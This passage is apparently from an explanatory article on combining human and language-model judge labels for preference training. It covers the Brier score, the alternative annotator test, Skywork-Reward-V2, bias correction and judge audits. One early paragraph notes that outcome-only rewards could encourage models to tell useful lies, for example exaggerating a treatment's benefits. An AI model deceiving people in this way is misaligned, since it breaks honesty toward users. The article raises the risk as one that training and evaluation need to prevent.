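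A scoring rule can make honesty the best strategy in such a test. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a model's true confidence is 70%, its expected score depends on what it reports:

- reporting 70%: 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21
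- reporting 90%: 0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25

Exaggerated confidence makes the expected score worse, whereas it might win over an annotator or a judge.

Kazeev and Phan consider the objection that preferences give the public a democratic say. They reply that a majority can be wrong, and that whose preferences count depends in practice on annotation budgets. They also consider the objection that their standards of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are Western. They accept that any defence of the standards comes from some tradition, but argue that accuracy can be checked against reality in a way that views on gender roles, for example, cannot.

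This argument is convincing for dates, measurements and forecasts, but less convincing as a case for removing people altogether, because someone still has to choose what to measure. Kazeev and Phan note that educational advice could be judged by later earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they make that choice depend on the user's goal. They also warn that rewarding outcomes alone could encourage useful lies. For example, exaggerating a treatment's benefits may improve patients' health by making them more likely to take it. They therefore require honesty even when a lie would lead to better outcomes.

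Outside checks can improve models, but the checks can be incomplete. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correctness instead of imitated human approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed all the available tests, about 34 per problem, but these left some inputs untested.

A computer-checked proof can be labeled correct without an annotator or a judge. The theorem and its proof are written in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it looks.

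The computer's check doesn't establish that the formal theorem means what its readers think it means. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally writes "two whole numbers" in the formal statement. The computer would accept a very short proof that has nothing to do with primes. Someone who knows what the theorem was meant to state still has to read the statement and its definitions, which may take up a few lines even when the proof runs to thousands.

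## How can human and model labels be combined and checked?

Suppose a developer needs labels for 10,000 pairs of answers but can afford only 2,000 human labels. A language model judge can label all 10,000 pairs cheaply, so the developer should use the human labels where they help most. The developer can use them to test whether the judge is fit to replace annotators, to guide the judge, to replace its least reliable labels, or to measure its bias.

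### When can a judge replace annotators?

An agreement figure doesn't answer this, because there is no accepted rule for how high it must be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that ends in a yes or a no. For preference labels, it works like this:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same random sample of pairs, usually 50 to 100.
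2. The researcher leaves out one annotator, say Anna. For each pair, the researcher works out what share of the other annotators agree with Anna and what share agree with the judge.
3. The researcher counts how often the judge matches the others at least as well as Anna does, and how often Anna matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count for both.
4. Human labels cost more, so the researcher subtracts an allowance, ε, from Anna's share. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
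5. A paired t-test shows whether the judge's share is significantly larger than Anna's reduced share. If so, the judge wins against Anna.
6. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the judge matches the other annotators better than Anna does on 12, Anna matches them better on 20, and the two tie on 68. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 80% and Anna's is 88%. If Anna is an expert, the allowance lowers her share to 68%, and the judge's 12-point lead is significant (p ≈ 0.02). If she is a crowdworker, the allowance lowers her share only to 78%, and the judge's 2-point lead isn't significant (p ≈ 0.36).

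A judge can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. This allowance, ε, reflects a decision about money, so a developer who reports that a judge passed should also report its value.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared chat answers and the source of the well-known 85% agreement figure. GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning came closest, winning against 40% of the annotators on average, short of the required half.

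GPT-4o's failure on MT-Bench is weak evidence that it was unfit as a judge. The experts there agreed with each other on only 66% of pairs and labelled about 82 items each, and a judge rarely passes when the annotators disagree a lot. But by this standard, the results on MT-Bench, the best-known dataset for judging chat answers, don't justify replacing its annotators.

A judge can also pass the test for one quality and fail it for another. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with those about shape. A developer should therefore run the test separately for each kind of judgment the labels will record.

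A judge can pass this test even if some of its labels are false. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge in this test reproduces the annotators' majority vote. If all three annotators prefer a careful answer that names the wrong president, the ideal judge prefers it too, and a judge that prefers the answer with the right name loses to each annotator on that pair. The test shows whether a judge can replace these annotators on this task, so if the labels should record what is true, the annotators must check the facts first.

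### Guiding the judge with human labels

A small number of human labels can influence a much larger number of model labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used human labels to decide which to trust. It kept 26 million and used them to train reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The first stage covered just under a million pairs and ran for eight rounds:

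1. People label some of the pairs. They may use search engines and language models, must search when a fact needs checking, and make the final choice themselves.
2. The researchers train a reward model on pairs labelled by judges and test it on the pairs labelled by people.
3. For each human-labelled pair that the reward model gets wrong, a program retrieves eight similar pairs that nobody has checked. If the reward model gives the right answer a probability p above 0.5, the program retrieves 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is four for p = 0.6 and one for p = 0.9.
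4. Several judges label the retrieved pairs and the researchers combine their verdicts. Each judge's prompt includes up to eight similar pairs with human labels as worked examples.

The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers trained another reward model using only human-verified pairs. They kept a public pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the judges or the best reward model from the first stage. They also tried reversing the labels of the discarded pairs. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%.

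Liu and colleagues say that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. The real number may be much lower, since the team made 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each annotation cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

To find out how much the human labels contributed, Liu and colleagues ran the first stage with and without them. These are the reward models' average benchmark scores after eight rounds:

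| Method | Rejected pairs left out | Rejected pairs added with labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Judges and a reward model, no human labels | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Judges guided by human labels | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Training on the original, unfiltered labels gave 72.2, so filtering without human help added only 2 points.

In another experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also saw a model's notes on what a good answer to that prompt needed, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and language models. Most of the gain therefore came from giving annotators better ways to check the answers.

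This also complicates the comparison with judges. In the early rounds, the judges were mostly chat models without search, so some of the human advantage may come from having tools. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to use the newest reasoning models at scale, and a 2026 judge with search might need less human guidance.

The guided labels improved judgments of correctness as well as taste. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right, the 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 80.0%, compared with 62.9% for the team's previous model of that size.

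Liu and colleagues suggest planning a budget with illustrative prices of $0.50 per human label, $0.05 per guided judge label and $0.01 per automatic check in the second stage. At these prices, $50,000 could buy 50,000 human labels ($25,000), 200,000 guided labels ($10,000) and 1.5 million automatic checks ($15,000). An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs from an earlier version of the data beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

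### Which pairs should people label?

Replacing a judge's label with a person's helps only where the person is more likely to be right. Suppose people mislabel 20% of pairs, while the judge mislabels 10% of 9,000 easy pairs and 40% of 1,000 hard ones. The judge alone makes 900 + 400 = 1,300 mistakes. If people relabel the 1,000 hard pairs, the total falls to 1,100. If they relabel 1,000 random pairs, it rises to 1,370, because most of those pairs are easy ones, which the judge labels more accurately than people do.

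Routing means sending selected pairs to people, and it depends on knowing which pairs are hard. Developers often select the pairs on which the judge is uncertain, which worked in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. However, this method misses the pairs on which the judge is confidently wrong. It also selects many pairs whose answers are about equally good, where people disagree too and another label adds little.

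The Skywork annotators, by contrast, prioritized pairs that models had marked as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better. This makes sense when human labels serve as examples for judges, because an example with a doubtful label may mislead them.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which pairs a biased judge should label when a small human sample is also available. A label that seems informative may reveal little about human preferences. For example, if the better answer in every pair is also the longer one, we can't tell from the judge's choices whether it is responding to quality or length. The paper's method, NAOD, looks for pairs that remain informative after accounting for the judge's bias, and prioritizes information that would change the policy.

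They tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena with 17 judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Regret measures how far the resulting policy is from one based on human preferences, so lower is better:

| How the pairs were chosen | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain outcome | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most informative, ignoring the judge's bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
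| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD had less than half the regret of choosing pairs at random, but its accuracy in predicting human choices was only 0.05 points higher. The regret is also an indirect measure, because Du and colleagues calculated it from a simple reward model fitted to other human votes and didn't train a language model. Choosing the most uncertain pairs did much worse than choosing at random, and this result is clearer than NAOD's advantage.

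There is less evidence about which pairs people should label. Melikidze and colleagues compared several selection methods for ActiveUltraFeedback, but they used a model judge for all the labels to keep costs down. Their results therefore can't show where a person's label would have been better than the judge's.

Any selection of pairs can also invalidate an earlier check of the judge. Suppose a judge overrates answers with bullet points by 10 points on factual questions and underrates them by 10 on creative writing. In a sample with equal numbers of both, the errors cancel and the judge looks unbiased. If the developer then selects pairs that are 80% factual, the judge overrates answers with bullet points by an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points.

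The simplest protection is to measure bias on a separate random sample. Alternatively, the developer can record each pair's chance of selection and weight its human label by the inverse of that chance. If uncertain pairs have a 50% chance and the others 5%, a label on an uncertain pair counts twice and a label on any other pair counts 20 times. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) describes research that combines routing with statistical correction, including a method that uses a model's stated confidence to decide which items people label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to rankings in which the choice of each new comparison depends on earlier votes.

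### Estimating the judge's bias and subtracting it

Suppose each of the 10,000 pairs contains one answer from model A and one from model B, and the judge prefers A's answer in 60% of them. On 500 pairs that people have also labelled, the judge prefers A in 62% and people prefer A in 55%. The judge therefore favours A by 7 points more than people do. Subtracting this gives an estimate of what people would say about all the pairs:

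corrected share = 60% − (62% − 55%) = 53%

This method, called prediction-powered inference, does much better than pooling the labels. If the developer added the 500 human labels to the judge's 10,000, A's win rate would be (275 + 6,000) / 10,500 = 59.8%, and almost all of the bias would remain.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of the corrected figure:

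variance = p(1 − p) / n + (d − b²) / m

Here p is the judge's 60%, n is 10,000, b is the bias of 0.07, m is 500, and d is the share of the 500 pairs on which the judge and people disagree. The bias alone means d must be at least 7%.

| Estimate | Share preferring A, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% ± 1.0 points |
| People alone, 500 labels | 55% ± 4.4 |
| Corrected, 7% disagreement | 53% ± 2.4 |
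| Corrected, 10% disagreement | 53% ± 2.9 |
| Corrected, 25% disagreement | 53% ± 4.4 |

The judge's estimate has the smallest margin of error, but it is biased. When judge and human labels differ on 25% of comparisons, which is common for close pairs, the corrected estimate is no more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

A refinement called power tuning gives the judge's labels less weight when they predict human choices poorly. The judge preferred A in 62% of the 500 pairs but in only 60% of all pairs, which suggests that the 500 happened to favour A by 2 points. The full correction therefore lowers the human figure from 55% to 53%. With 25% disagreement between the judge and humans, the best adjustment is only about 1 point, which gives 54% ± 3.8 points. This estimate is about as precise as one from 650 human labels without a judge, a modest gain that fits the limit proved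 by Dorner and colleagues.

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- The 500 pairs are a random sample of the same kind of material as the 10,000, and the developer drew them separately.
- The judge uses the same prompt and procedure on both sets, including any swapping of the answers.
- The pairs are independent. Fifty pairs from one prompt contain less information than 50 pairs from different prompts.
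- The human labels record what the developer wants to know.

### Can developers correct the training itself?

The estimate of 53% doesn't show which of the judge's 6,000 labels for A are wrong, so it can't repair a training set by itself. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to the loss in direct preference optimization:

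corrected loss = average loss on the judge's labels − average of (loss with the judge's label − loss with the human label)

The second average covers only pairs that people have labelled. When the judge and the person agree, their losses cancel. Suppose the policy favours answer A by 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so the loss is 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B. If the judge chose A and the person chose B, the judge's loss minus the person's is −1. Subtracting this difference raises the overall loss, which training can then lower by making the policy favour A less in similar cases. A few human labels can therefore counteract a repeated error by the judge, as long as the labelled sample contains examples of it.

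The human-labelled answers may come from an older model than the one in training. Xia and colleagues therefore weight each pair by how much more likely the current model is than the older one to write both answers. If each answer is twice as likely, the pair counts 2 × 2 = 4 times. These weights can become extreme with long answers. If the current model gives every token of a 100-token answer a 5% higher probability, the answer is 1.05^100 ≈ 131 times as likely, and a pair of them counts about 17,000 times. A developer can cap the weights so that a few pairs don't dominate, but this brings back some of the bias that the weights are meant to correct.

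In experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the corrected methods did better than simply mixing human and model labels. Xia and colleagues report results close to those of a policy trained entirely on human labels.

DIAL, the method by Cai and colleagues, uses human comparisons to adjust a ranking learned from many judges. A developer who ranks 21 models from human comparisons alone has to estimate 20 independent score differences. If people's scores are a stretched or compressed version of the scores the judges share, the developer has to estimate only one number from the human comparisons, the scaling factor.

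Cai and colleagues prove how the two approaches compare when there are many human comparisons and the judges' shared scores are known. With n comparisons, the expected error in predicting human choices, measured as extra log loss, is approximately

people alone: 20 / (2n)

people and judges: 1 / (2n) + mismatch

where the mismatch is the error that remains even when the judges' scores fit human choices as well as they can. With 500 human comparisons, the errors are 0.020 and 0.001 + mismatch, so using the judges helps if the mismatch is below 0.019. With 5,000 comparisons, the mismatch has to be below 0.0019. A biased panel can therefore be useful when human labels are scarce and harmful when they are plentiful.

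Because the developer doesn't know the mismatch between the judges and people in advance, DIAL sets the weight on the judges by leaving out human comparisons one at a time and checking which weight predicts them best. It can also use the main ways in which the judges differ from each other, in case people agree with some judges and not the rest. But if people care about something that doesn't affect any judge's scores, no combination of those scores will reflect it, and the ranking has to rely on the human comparisons.

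### What if the human labels are wrong about facts?

All these corrections treat the human label as the right answer. When people's factual mistakes consistently lean one way, the correction replaces the judge's bias with theirs. Suppose a careful check against sources would have favoured A in 62% of the 500 pairs, as the judge did. In that case, the judge's 60% was right, and the correction moved the estimate 7 points away from the truth.

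Collecting more labels of the same kind would only narrow the margin of error around 53%. DIAL would rely more on human labels as they accumulated, and the corrected training loss would train the policy to repeat human mistakes. In a project like Skywork's, a consistent mistake in the human labels could spread to millions of automatically checked pairs. This risk is realistic because Hosking and colleagues found that people overlook factual errors in assertive answers.

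For the same money, a few careful labels can give a more accurate estimate than many quick ones. Suppose a label checked against sources costs five times as much as a quick one, so the developer can buy either 100 checked labels or 500 quick ones. With 25% disagreement, the corrected estimate from 100 accurate labels is typically off by about 5 points because the sample is small. The estimate from 500 quick labels with a 7-point bias is typically off by about 7.4 points. If the quick labels had a bias of only 2 points, their typical error would be about 3 points, and they would be the better choice.

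Developers can find out which case applies by having a few people check a random sample of the quick labels against sources or verified references. They can also ask annotators separately which answer they prefer and whether each answer is true, because a single choice mixes the two judgments.

### How should developers audit a judge?

In October 2026, Google published advice on auditing model judges. The advice has three parts, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

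Google recommends first checking whether a judge gives the same output the same score on repeated runs. Large swings suggest that the scoring instructions are ambiguous. This check needs no human labels, but it can't show that the scores are right. Norman and colleagues found that highly repeatable judges can still have a strong position bias.

The advice also calls for comparing the judge with human experts and correcting the agreement for chance, as Cohen's kappa does. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. A judge can have high raw agreement and still miss most bad answers. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, fourteen models assessed feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The models recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback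 but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If 90% of the feedback is correct, a judge with those rates is right about 89% of the time (0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 25%), slightly less often than one that accepts everything. An audit should therefore report separately how often the judge accepts good answers and how often it catches bad ones.

Google advises using several judges. Each can score one criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy, and at least two different models should assess the same output. Google says that comparing their assessments can reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring because judges from different developers often make the same mistakes. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs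 are highly correlated.

The AICET study compared voting with a correction based on human labels:

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8% |
| Reject an output if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it | 2.8% |
| Statistical correction from five human-labelled datasets | 1.2% |

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates that the correction took about 200 person-hours of human work. The four-vote rule worked almost as well without that work, but it suits these judges because they accept too much. With judges that reject too much, the rule would make the results worse, so a developer needs some human labels to know which kind of judge they are using.

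An audit of all subjects together can also miss a serious problem in one of them. If legal questions make up 5% of a random sample of 500 pairs, the audit includes only 25. With 25% disagreement, the estimate of the judge's bias on legal questions has a margin of about ±20 points. A developer who cares about one subject should sample more of it, then weight the results by its true share. For small budgets, *Metric Match* (2026) proposes using the scores of several judges to guide which texts people label. This method aims to estimate accurately how well the judge matches people, but a margin of error is easier to calculate from a random sample.

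The developer with 2,000 human labels could spend 300 on the replacement test, with three annotators labelling 100 pairs each, and 700 on a random audit. The other 1,000 could serve as worked examples for the judge or replace its labels on hard pairs. The developer should keep the audit pairs out of the judge's prompts and training data, because a judge given their human labels will look more accurate on those pairs than on new ones. Some of the 700 should be saved for later in training, when the policy's answers will have changed.
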